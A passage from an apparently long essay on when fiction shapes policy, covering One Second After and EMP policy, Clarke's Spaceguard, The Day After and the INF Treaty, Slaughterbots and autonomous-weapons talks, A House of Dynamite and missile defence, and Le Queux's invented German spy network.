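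A story may also arrive when a decision is already due. *WarGames* is the closest case, because the NSA wanted a larger role and Carter's directive was due for revision. At such a time, a little influence can produce quick results, so the story can look more powerful than it was. The decision might well have come anyway, perhaps later or on different terms.

*Contagion* came out in 2011, before the shock, and Matt Hancock remembered it when the shock came. The comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 may have similarly renewed interest in older stories about asteroid strikes when it hit Jupiter in 1994. An official can have such a story in mind on the first day of a crisis, before any commission has reported, though the story does not open the policy window either. Its author cannot know who that official will be, and no campaigner in 2011 would have thought to arrange a private screening for Hancock.

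A story's effect at release can therefore be a poor measure of its eventual influence. Taken too far, this argument would excuse every failure, because admirers of any ignored novel could say that its disaster hasn't happened yet. People also remember selectively. After a pandemic, they recall the film that got the vaccine shortage right and forget the less accurate ones.

The two cases differ in more than timing, so they can't show how much timing matters by itself. Chesney faced a hostile prime minister, Gladstone, and asked for a general increase in spending. The lesson Hancock took from *Contagion* concerned a number in a contract he was about to sign. If Hancock had shared Gladstone's view of alarmism, seeing the film would have made little difference.

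## Must the story show a checkable danger and a remedy officials can order?

Matt Hancock could act on what he remembered of *Contagion* because he was negotiating a vaccine order and could change the quantity. Writers can't arrange that, but they control the story's content, which two of the four conditions concern: a danger specific enough for an expert to check, and a measure that some official has the power to order. The American cases include a novel that describes a danger in detail but offers no easy remedy, a novel whose remedy NASA later took up, and a film that depressed a president without suggesting anything he should do.

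### A pulse over Kansas

In William Forstchen's *One Second After* (2009), enemies of the United States explode nuclear warheads over the country, too high to harm anyone directly, but the resulting electromagnetic pulse (EMP) knocks out almost every electronic device. The hero is a retired colonel who teaches history at a small college in North Carolina and, as Offgrid's *William R. Forstchen Interview* recounts, reluctantly takes charge of his community. The attack takes little equipment. The American Spectator's review, *One Second Too Late*, describes a missile fired from a barge several hundred miles offshore, whose warhead explodes 300 miles above Kansas. Forstchen uses three missiles, though the reviewer thinks one would be enough.

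Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons loose in the upper air, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths. Moving together, the electrons radiate an intense pulse over everything in line of sight, which from that height above Kansas is most of the continental United States. This pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can upset or burn out electronics. A much slower pulse follows as the explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Like a solar storm, it drives currents through long power lines, and these can overheat the large transformers the grid depends on. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, so replacing many at once could take years, leaving water pumps, refrigerators and fuel stations without power.

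Some links in this chain are much easier to check than others. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and street lights failed in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away, which showed that the pulse is real. Engineers can also expose a relay or a transformer to a simulated pulse and see whether it survives. But nobody can test how many people would die in a year without electricity, which is the part readers remember.

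Congress already knew about the danger in 2009. It had created a commission on EMP attack in a law passed in 2000, and the commission's reports in 2004 and 2008 warned that a pulse could disable the grid and much else for a long time. According to The Blaze's *For the Record One Second After More Fact Than Fiction* (2016), Forstchen decided to write the novel after a former speaker of the House explained the threat to him. This was presumably Newt Gingrich, who had written six books with Forstchen and contributed the foreword. Gingrich had access to officials and believed the threat was serious, but he no longer held office, so he couldn't order anything himself.

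The publisher's blurb on Prince Books' page for *One Second After* claims that the book was cited on the floor of Congress months before publication. The mention that best fits this claim came at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008, when Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland Republican who had campaigned on EMP for years, said he had read an advance copy. He said that in the book about 90 per cent of Americans are dead within a year, and asked William Graham, the chairman of the EMP commission, whether that was realistic. Graham said it was in the right range, because the country could probably support about 30 million people as a rural economy.

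An expert had therefore publicly checked the story and approved it. But in his answer, Graham compared modern America with its past and did not estimate how much of the grid would fail, how quickly utilities could restore it, or what help would arrive in the meantime, all of which affect the death toll. His reply also gave a novelist's figure the authority of an official commission.

Engineers still disagree about the damage. In April 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, reported that a high-altitude explosion could black out a region but would not bring down the grid nationwide. Veterans of the commission thought the institute had assumed too weak a pulse. Utilities have a reason to prefer the milder estimate because they would have to pay for much of the protection. The commission's veterans had spent nearly two decades arguing for the severe one. An official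 who asked staff whether *One Second After* could happen would have learned that the pulse is real, that a long regional blackout is plausible, and that experts disagree about whether the whole country would collapse.

### What the president could order

On 26 March 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on electromagnetic pulses (EMPs). The Department of Energy's *President Trump Signs Executive Order for Resilience Against Electromagnetic Pulses* (2019) called it the first comprehensive government-wide policy on the subject. The order covers pulses caused by nuclear explosions at altitudes of about 40 kilometres or higher and by natural disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. Congressman Doug Lamborn, a co-chair of the Congressional EMP Caucus, welcomed the order in *Congressman Lamborn's Statement on the President's Executive Order Regarding EMPs* (2019), saying that people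 had understood the threat for decades but national leaders had failed to act.

Trump's order included research into that supposedly well-understood threat. According to the Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative think tank that supported the order, agencies had to identify the infrastructure at risk, better understand the effects of a pulse and evaluate ways to reduce them, as well as strengthen existing systems and plan a response. WaterISAC's *White House Identifies Tasks for EMP Preparedness and Response* (2019) notes that the Department of Homeland Security had 90 days to list the national functions and supporting systems whose loss could be catastrophic.

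Any president can give instructions like these to federal departments. Protecting the grid is harder because private companies own much of it. *Executive Order 13865* (Trump, 2019) provided for information-sharing and for incentives "as appropriate", and asked for "cost-effective approaches". Binding reliability standards for the grid are written by an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The commission had approved a stronger standard for natural magnetic disturbances in November 2018, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Resilience Against EMPs*. Such a standard may also help against the slow part of a nuclear pulse, which resembles a solar storm, but it does little against the fast part, which destroys electronics in the novel.

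The order came ten years after *One Second After*, and the commission's reports, the caucus in Congress and the regulators' work on solar storms are more direct explanations for it than the novel. Bartlett's question shows that the novel got attention. It may also have kept up interest in the subject among voters and members of Congress who would never have read a commission report. But the people who used it in Congress already believed in the danger, and its mechanism hadn't persuaded the sceptics.

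### A remedy with a borrowed name

Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) begins with an asteroid that destroys several Italian cities in 2077. Governments respond by building Spaceguard, a system that watches for anything else on course to hit the Earth. Decades later it detects an alien spacecraft, and the rest of the novel is about exploring the ship. Clarke gives Spaceguard only a few pages, mainly to start the plot, but it is a remedy that a real agency could copy.

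Planetary defence, as NASA now calls this work, is only partly a matter of security policy. Asteroids could cause mass death, but they have no intentions, and no foreign government gains from them. A civilian space agency does most of the searching. The case is easier than most because a telescope survey doesn't alarm a rival or threaten anyone's business.

Astronomers were already looking for asteroids when Clarke wrote his novel. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, dates the first few surveys, which used photographic plates, to the early 1970s. The policy began in the early 1990s, when Congress asked NASA how to find dangerous asteroids much faster. In January 1992, a group led by the NASA scientist David Morrison responded with a NASA report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, which credits Clarke's novel for the name.

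The group proposed six telescopes around the world, each with a mirror 2.5 metres across. It expected them to raise the discovery rate from a few asteroids a month to as many as a thousand, and to shorten a nearly complete census of the large ones from several centuries to about 25 years. Landis and colleagues put the cost at about $50 million for equipment and $10 million to $15 million a year to run it, so the whole census would have cost roughly $300 million to $425 million in 1990 dollars. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro thought this very cheap. They calculated that the impact of an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people.

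That same month, scientists met at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory to discuss another proposal, intercepting asteroids to deflect or destroy them, according to NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop*. Searching had the great advantage that governments could start before deciding how to intercept anything. *The Spaceguard Survey* explains that an asteroid on a dangerous orbit would typically pass fairly near the Earth hundreds of times before it hit, so a completed survey should leave ample time to decide what to do. New comets would give much less warning.

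A cheap plan and a good name didn't get the telescopes built. In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers watched. Landis and colleagues say this gave "significant impetus" to what became NASA's programme. The comet harmed nobody, so, like a novel, it doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But it was real, and it showed that large collisions still happen in the solar system. This suggests that a real event doesn't always need victims to attract officials' attention, at least when a proposal is ready and few people object to it.

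In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across within ten years. NASA couldn't afford the telescope network proposed for this purpose in 1992, so it paid to modify older telescopes that astronomers hardly used, and borrowed others from the Air Force. It reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

Astronomers estimate the total number of large asteroids partly from how often they rediscover known ones. If nine out of ten large asteroids that turn up in a new search are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 90 per cent complete, once astronomers correct for those that are unusually hard to see. NASA could therefore report progress every year, and Congress could tell whether its money was achieving anything.

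The next goal shows how much money still matters. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Smaller asteroids are much fainter and more numerous, and some orbits keep them out of view from the ground for decades. NASA missed the deadline, and Landis and colleagues estimated that more than 60 per cent of these objects were still undiscovered after over two decades of searching. They expect NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope planned for launch in 2027, to reach the 90 per cent goal within a decade of launch if large telescopes on the ground help. In 2015 NASA passed over an earlier version that competed for funds as a science mission. The agency, the kind of measure and the test of success were the same as in 1998, but Congress had set a harder target without securing a telescope able to meet it.

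The name is Clarke's only documented contribution, and it had some use as a memorable label for a technical proposal. Nobody has shown that NASA searched for asteroids because of his novel, and the science would probably have led to a telescope survey without him. On the scale of five degrees of influence, this is attention at most, even though the remedy in the story closely resembles the one governments adopted.

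### A catastrophe that both sides could claim

When ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, viewers already knew that nuclear weapons kill. The film shows a crisis over Germany growing into a nuclear war, then follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas. Its audience of 100 million was more than two-fifths of the population, and according to Political Wire's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023), 62 per cent of the television sets in use that night were tuned to it. Reagan had already seen it at Camp David. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

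Reagan had the same authority and taste for films as when he watched *WarGames* four months earlier, but he reacted differently. His diary records no request for a study or a new policy. He wrote that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happened. Building a deterrent, a force strong enough to make an enemy afraid to attack, was already his policy.

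The film did not recommend a policy, so both he and his opponents could supply their own. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, told an interviewer that it did not suggest whether America should arm or disarm. But Underwood quotes the screenwriter, Edward Hume, calling it sympathetic to disarmament, and Alfred Schneider, ABC's head of broadcasting standards, saying that it showed the core of the case for a nuclear freeze, a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals. Peace groups held teach-ins and vigils around the broadcast. In West Germany, where the Americans were about to deploy new Pershing II missiles, a distributor booked the film into 30 cinemas for early December, hoping to change minds in the government.

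Conservatives disagreed about how to respond to the film. A commentary in *National Review* praised ABC for showing what might happen if deterrence lost credibility. Reed Irvine, in the *Washington Times*, complained that the film was delighting supporters of the freeze just before the missiles arrived. Reagan's approach was closer to *National Review*'s. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda but planned to "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue his existing policy.

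His staff planned to counter the film in two phases, according to Underwood. Before the broadcast, officials were to ask, without seeming anxious, whether frightening entertainment about nuclear war was good for society, and to say they hoped viewers would support Reagan's arms-reduction talks. Their response after the broadcast would depend on how much anti-nuclear feeling the film produced. David Gergen, the White House communications director, told reporters that the film did not answer the central question of how to prevent such a catastrophe.

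The complaint was a good debating point because it was true. Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman, made it too, and *Time* magazine criticised the film for offering so little information. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz gave ABC's viewers the administration's answer, which was deterrence and arms reduction. A panel followed with guests including Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and Carl Sagan, but nobody from the freeze movement. The host, Ted Koppel, asked the guests how to avoid a nuclear war, and they could not agree. A 17-year-old viewer asked a reporter how they could ever agree with the Russians if they couldn't agree with each other.

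The Pershing deployment went ahead despite the film, and on 23 November, three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons in protest. Surveys found little change in viewers' opinions. The film reached a large audience and saddened the president, but it led to no new measure because it did not favour any one of the measures already under discussion.

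### Did the film lead to the INF Treaty?

Many people now believe the film had a delayed effect. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War* reports that Meyer said in a 2023 interview that the film had sent Reagan into a "tailspin" that ended with his signature. An August 2026 opinion piece in Jewish World Review claims that the film changed Reagan's mind about whether anyone could win a nuclear war.

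Both claims conflict with the dates. Reagan had said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In November 1981 he had proposed that both sides give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which is essentially what the treaty did six years later. The film can't have given him that conviction or that proposal, because he had both before it came out.

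Craig (2023), in *'The Day After'*, gives a more cautious version, in which the film was one of several events in the autumn of 1983 that changed Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The others include the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner, the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow. Craig also writes that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along and that his staff hid this. On this account, the film mattered because it strengthened a feeling Reagan already had, which is how Kingdon thought symbols generally work.

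Craig's best evidence is a briefing on American plans for nuclear war, which Reagan attended soon after seeing the film and found deeply sobering. Craig quotes him comparing the sequence of events in the briefing with the film's. Reagan doesn't make that comparison in his diary entry for that day, 18 November, but he does explain that the Joint Chiefs had worked on the plan for two years in response to a request he made in October 1981. The film may have helped him picture what the generals told him, but it didn't prompt the meeting. This also wasn't his first look at the projected losses. History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* describes papers for a 1982 briefing that forecast up to 80 million American losses.

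The same entry also records a different reason for changing approach. Reagan and Shultz discussed setting up a small group of experts to open channels to Moscow, because Reagan had come to think the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should reassure them. Griffin attributes Reagan's more conciliatory speech of January 1984 to the dangerous incidents of the previous year and to his growing awareness of Soviet fear. In the speech, Reagan imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple sheltering from the rain and finding that they had much in common, but he still argued that peace depended on whether the Soviet government wanted it.

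Most explanations of the treaty point to later events. The National Security Archive (2016) cites Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, which many American officials dismissed as propaganda but Reagan welcomed. The two leaders met at Reykjavik that October. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* describes an older dispute over whether Reagan's arms build-up forced the Soviets to negotiate, which several former Soviet leaders have denied. The Miller Center's *Does 'The Brink of War' ring true?* reproduces an exchange in which one participant names Reykjavik as the turning point and the other names the deployment of the Pershing missiles. The film's German distributor had hoped it would keep those missiles out, but if the second participant is right, the treaty owed more to the missiles than to the film.

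*The Day After* may still have contributed slightly to the treaty. A president who had felt the horror of nuclear war, even on a screen, might have been more willing to believe Gorbachev when his own officials did not. But the treaty came four years after the film, under a new Soviet leader, and no document from the negotiations links a decision to the film. Meyer may also be more inclined than most people to believe that his work prevented a war.

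### A test for a remedy

For any measure that a story proposes or implies, these cases suggest asking who can order it, what authority they would use, what it would cost, who would pay, and how officials would know it had worked. The answers differ a good deal between measures.

| Measure | Who can order it | Authority | Cost | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 90% of large asteroids | Congress, through NASA | A direction to the agency, with funding | Low, and public | Estimated share found, which NASA can report each year |
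| List systems at risk from an EMP | The president | An executive order to departments | Mostly staff time | A list, due in 90 days |
| Protect the grid against a nuclear EMP | Regulators and grid owners | Reliability standards, which in 2019 covered natural disturbances | Disputed, and partly private | Tests on equipment, but none on the whole grid |
| Freeze nuclear arsenals | The American and Soviet governments together | An agreement between them | Weapons that each side would give up | Inspections could show compliance, but nothing could prove that the freeze had prevented a war |

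A remedy needs a named office because, without one, people who agree that something must be done can wait for each other to act. "The government should protect the grid" sounds like one instruction but requires action from a regulator, an industry body and many companies. Trump could order the first steps on his own, and those were the steps with deadlines. High rank doesn't guarantee the authority to order a remedy. A president outranks the head of a regulatory commission but may lack the power to write its rules, and one superpower cannot order another to freeze its arsenal.

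A remedy's cost matters partly because of who pays it. The asteroid survey cost taxpayers a small sum and required nothing of any industry, whereas protecting the grid would impose costs on companies that can hire engineers to dispute the danger. If an author leaves out the price, a finance ministry can also easily supply a frighteningly high estimate.

The last question is hardest to answer for rare disasters, since a year without one proves very little. Defenders of deterrence pointed to 38 years without nuclear war, but supporters of a freeze would have claimed the same success if those years had followed one. NASA avoided this problem by measuring its progress in finding asteroids, since each new orbit in the catalogue removes some of the uncertainty. An indirect measure like this has to be closely tied to the danger. The list of systems at risk from an EMP is easy to check, but a department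 could deliver it on time without making any transformer less vulnerable.

The story doesn't have to answer these questions. *WarGames* gave Reagan no directive to sign, but the National Security Agency supplied one. Someone with access to the official does need to have the answers ready. An author who doesn't know of such a person would do well to work them out before publishing, whether the subject is asteroids or AI. Otherwise the official is likely to treat the warning as support for the existing policy, as Reagan did after *The Day After*.

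## Why do some well-made warnings leave policy unchanged?

Unlike *The Day After*, the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) explicitly called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its makers showed it to diplomats meeting to discuss such weapons, but nine years later there is no ban. *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a thriller about a nuclear missile that American defences fail to stop, appeared while the United States was planning a vast new missile shield. The Pentagon agency responsible for missile defence wrote a memo on why the film was wrong.

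### A million drones in a shipping container

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further human action. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, first opposed these weapons through dozens of talks, a delegation to the White House and a 2015 open letter that 4,667 AI researchers signed (Russell, 2022). In 2016, as he recalls in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a senior American defence official told a meeting that his experts saw no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell's objection had never been about Skynet, so he decided to make a film that nobody could misunderstand.

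In *Slaughterbots*, the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off an explosive charge. Unidentified attackers later use such drones against members of Congress and university students.

Russell's main worry is the number of drones one person could launch. He thinks a drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill someone at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. If they were autonomous, one person could launch them all without needing a million pilots. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that anyone who wanted a few dozen might as well fly them by hand, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands.

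This is also why Russell thought a treaty could work even if small groups could still build a few drones. His model was the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the treaty has kept large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies must check who is placing big orders. He wanted drone manufacturers to make the same checks.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted that the technology existed. But in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called the film good propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to:

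- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought chicken wire would stop the drones in the film, and noted that the American government was already working on ways to jam drones and shoot them down. He also doubted that a treaty would prevent terrorists from building crude versions.

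Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018 that they still thought autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, and that the history of earlier bans did not support Scharre's pessimism. Russell had already told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. A Navy laser could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and a defending swarm would have to be in place wherever an attack might come. He admitted that he knew nothing about the classified work on defences.

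Some parts of this dispute are easy to test. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre set off a three-gram charge against a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. Laboratory tests can't show whether governments would build millions of these drones, because that is a prediction about policy. If Scharre is right that they wouldn't, governments should give up very little by promising not to build them. An official who consulted experts would have learned that the parts work and that analysts disagree about the catastrophe, much as with *One Second After*.

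### A room in which every member has a veto

The diplomats were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its member states, which now number 128, decide by consensus. Any one of them can block a new rule, which makes each what political scientists call a veto player. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons therefore had to persuade every government that opposed it, whereas Reagan could sign his computer directive without convincing anyone else.

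*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), a campaign group's account of the meetings, says that Russell screened the film on 13 November 2017, the first day of the formal expert group's first session. Brazil and Iraq called for a ban that day and Uganda joined them that Friday, bringing the total to 22 states. The film probably had little to do with this, since governments usually settle such positions before their diplomats travel. Israel, Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States repeated their opposition. The members agreed to ten more days of talks in 2018, although campaigners had asked for at least four weeks. Even the 2017 session had been in doubt because members hadn't paid their dues, with Brazil owing the most.

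The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners had made this objection easier to raise. Russell says that two years earlier, Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners were insisting that the weapons could be developed "within 20 to 30 years", while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most.

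Events soon weakened the ambassador's objection. A 2021 UN report said that Turkish-made Kargu drones had autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and Fortune (2021) mentions reports that Azerbaijan had used similar munitions against Armenia. Yet the CCW review conference in December 2021 agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

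The opponents' interests explain this better than any doubt about the technology, because heeding the film would have meant giving up weapons they were funding. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* points out that Russia and the United States were developing autonomous weapons and preferred a code of conduct to a binding agreement. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

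Russell had foreseen this problem and tried to appeal to the great powers' self-interest. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he was persuaded that they would make America less secure. Russell hoped cheap swarms would worry the great powers for the same reason. But after he made the argument in Geneva in 2015, he was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and unpopular with the Americans and the British. Nixon had also been able to act without anyone else's consent.

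In late 2019 a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons met privately in Boston and considered banning only those below a certain weight and explosive payload. This would outlaw the small drones in the film but let the great powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Governments had set a similar limit in 1868, when they banned exploding ammunition below 400 grams. The compromise shows that the film's makers asked for much more than its plot required. Russell thought it was better than nothing, but feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit. Governments haven't adopted this limited ban either, so we can't tell whether a film that asked for less would have achieved more.

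### The vote and the veto in 2026

Russell predicted in 2022 that the issue would move to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It did, and 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes the Assembly as a more flexible venue that can apply moral and political pressure. But its resolutions don't bind any state, even those that vote for them.

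The CCW held its next review conference a month later. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise, under which an expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

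This is more than the conference achieved in 2021. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and they now have a mandate to write one. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes a campaigner who called the result "pushing the can down the road". Any binding rules under the CCW will still need everyone's consent. In 2017 Russell thought a ban within a decade was less likely than not, and the new mandate runs past 2027.

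The film attracted attention. Scharre counted more than two million views in its first six weeks, and Russell later put the figure at about 75 million. Pictures from it also gradually replaced Terminators in news illustrations, and the association with Terminators was one of the misunderstandings Russell wanted to correct. It is much harder to link the film to the growth in support for binding rules, because states also had several years of real drone warfare to consider.

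Those years of war have not produced a clear focusing event. A death in a drone attack doesn't by itself show whether a pilot or software chose the target, and Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far humans were involved. Autonomous weapons may already have killed people without anyone being able to prove it, but nothing resembling the massacre in the film has happened.

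### The agency with its own numbers

In *A House of Dynamite*, directed by Kathryn Bigelow, an unidentified enemy fires one nuclear missile at Chicago. American forces launch two interceptors from Alaska. One malfunctions and the other misses, and the president has a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate and against whom. An official gives an interceptor a 61 per cent chance of success. The defence secretary calls this a coin toss and complains that the system cost $50 billion.

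The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the real interceptors, wrote an internal memo to prepare its leaders for questions. It was dated 16 October 2025, eight days before the film reached Netflix. In the memo, which Bloomberg obtained and summarised, the agency dismissed the 61 per cent figure as based on earlier prototypes and said that the interceptors had been 100 per cent accurate in tests for more than a decade.

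The two figures come from different sets of tests. By the usual public count, the system has hit its target in 12 of 21 intercept tests since 1999, or 57 per cent. All four tests since 2014 succeeded. The newer interceptors may well be better, but four tests are too few to show that they are nearly perfect. If each test had a 61 per cent chance of success, four in a row would succeed about 14 per cent of the time (0.61⁴).

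By the same arithmetic, Bigelow's story is unlikely even on the film's own figure. If each of the two interceptors has a 39 per cent chance of failing, and one failure doesn't make the other more likely, both will fail about 15 per cent of the time. If commanders fire more interceptors, the chance that all of them fail is lower still. But Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the attack in the film was about as easy to stop as any could be. A real enemy could send several missiles, along with decoys.

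The expert who checks a story may have a stake in the answer. Latham gained by confirming the danger in *WarGames*, whereas the Missile Defense Agency had a reason to deny the danger in *A House of Dynamite*, because the film implied that the agency's main product didn't work. Both may still have answered honestly. The agency also cited the film's plot, which showed that deterrence can fail, as a reason to have missile defences.

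Critics of missile defence drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed such systems for decades, cited the film in arguing against Golden Dome, the shield that President Trump had ordered in January 2025. Congress had approved about $25 billion for Golden Dome in July, three months before the film came out, and the defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December continued to support the project. The film had no visible effect on the programme in the two months after its release. It could still matter later, as *Contagion* did after nine years, but evidence of an effect would have to include a decision that differs from what Congress and the Pentagon were already planning.

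Bigelow told interviewers she hoped people would talk about reducing nuclear stockpiles, but a viewer could just as easily come away from the film wanting better interceptors, or many more of them. It ends before the president makes his choice.

### Was a condition missing?

*A House of Dynamite* had a mechanism that experts could check, and it came out while officials were planning a new shield. But it offered no actionable remedy, and there is no sign that it found a receptive reader who had power over the programme and was not already committed. The four conditions would predict its lack of effect so far.

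*Slaughterbots* is a harder case because it had a mechanism, an explicit remedy and an audience of officials whose job was to discuss the subject. But it lacked one condition, an actionable remedy, because no official could order a treaty that 128 states had to accept. It met another only in part, because the receptive diplomats in the room had no power over the governments that objected.

That answer protects the four conditions from counterexamples a little too easily, so it should rest on evidence from before the outcome was known. For *Slaughterbots*, there is plenty. American and British delegates had resisted Russell's case in 2015, and within weeks of the premiere he rated his own chances as poor. The timing is more doubtful. The expert group was in session but had authority only to talk, so one analyst could call the timing good and another could call it bad.

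These cases suggest a fifth condition, that nobody who opposes the remedy can veto it. It fits the earlier cases quite well. The CIA could delay Reagan's directive but couldn't stop him signing it, and Hancock could overrule the officials who wanted a smaller vaccine order. But we drew this condition from failures, so it will naturally explain them, and it needs testing on cases whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as the Geneva talks. If the condition is right, the talks will not produce a binding treaty by 2028 unless the United States, Russia and Israel drop their opposition first.

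## How do governments draw the wrong lesson from a warning?

In July 1909 a British government committee concluded that Germany had an extensive network of spies in Britain. Germany had almost none, and some of the evidence came from newspaper readers competing for a £10 prize, which a weekly paper had offered to promote a spy story by William Le Queux. *Slaughterbots* failed because governments did not act on it, but after Le Queux's warnings the British government set up a secret agency and Parliament passed a harsher secrecy law, even though the army of spies he described did not exist.

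Misdirected uptake occurs when a story prompts a policy that does not address the danger it warned of. Officials may recognize the danger but blame the wrong people for it. They may understand the danger but choose a measure that does little to reduce it. Or their measure may make the danger worse, as could happen if officials read *AI 2027* as a case for racing China.

The mistake can start with the author or with the audience. Le Queux invented the culprits, and officials went looking for them. *WarGames* showed a real weakness in military computers, but after watching clips from the film, Congress passed a law to punish intruders.

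### An invasion planned around newspaper sales

Le Queux's serial "The Invasion of 1910" began in the Daily Mail in March 1906. *Staging the state of exception* (Morrison, 2025) recounts that Le Queux and Lord Roberts, a field marshal and national hero, spent four months touring southern and eastern England at the newspaper's expense to work out how a German army would attack. Alfred Harmsworth, the Mail's owner, told them that their strategy might be faultless but would be bad for circulation. He wanted the Germans to pass through every sizeable town so that he could sell more papers there. The serial added 80,000 to the Mail's circulation, and the book ran to 27 editions.

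Roberts wanted compulsory military service. He had made the same demand in the mid-1890s when he endorsed an earlier Le Queux serial, "The Poisoned Bullet", in which the invaders were still French and Russian.

The government investigated the invasion story and rejected it. In 1905 its main defence planning body, the Committee of Imperial Defence, had found that no enemy could land a force large enough to threaten Britain's independence. After the press campaign, Herbert Asquith chaired a new inquiry, which heard from Roberts. It concluded in October 1908 that a surprise attack was impossible, and Roberts did not get the conscription he wanted.

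Le Queux had more success with a secondary theme of the serial, in which German agents living in Britain wreck the railways as the invasion begins. He gave these agents their own book, *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), and claimed that more than 5,000 were really at work in the country. Spy stories were common by then. According to *In Service of Empire*, an article on the CIA's website, 300 or more spy novels were printed between 1901 and 1914. But few of their authors probably had Le Queux's connection to the War Office, where he knew the officer responsible for catching spies.

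### Readers' letters as evidence

That officer, James Edmonds, was the first witness before a secret subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence on 30 March 1909, according to The Independent's *Early secret agents*. He admitted that neither the police nor the Post Office had ever reported a case of espionage to the War Office, and complained that civilians were "curiously apathetic". He then described a large German spy organisation much like the one in Le Queux's book. He had no direct evidence that it planned to blow anything up, but said that "one can only assume their intentions".

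The subcommittee asked him for a list of known cases. A month earlier the Weekly News, which was about to serialise *Spies of the Kaiser*, had invited readers to report their encounters with spies and suggested they might have seen the photographs, charts and plans that spies were preparing. Le Queux passed on what he received, and Edmonds later confirmed that it was essential in filling out the War Office's thin file. One entry, credited to "a well-known novelist", described a motorist who nearly ran over a cyclist in a lane near Portsmouth. The cyclist, who had been looking at a map and making notes, swore in German.

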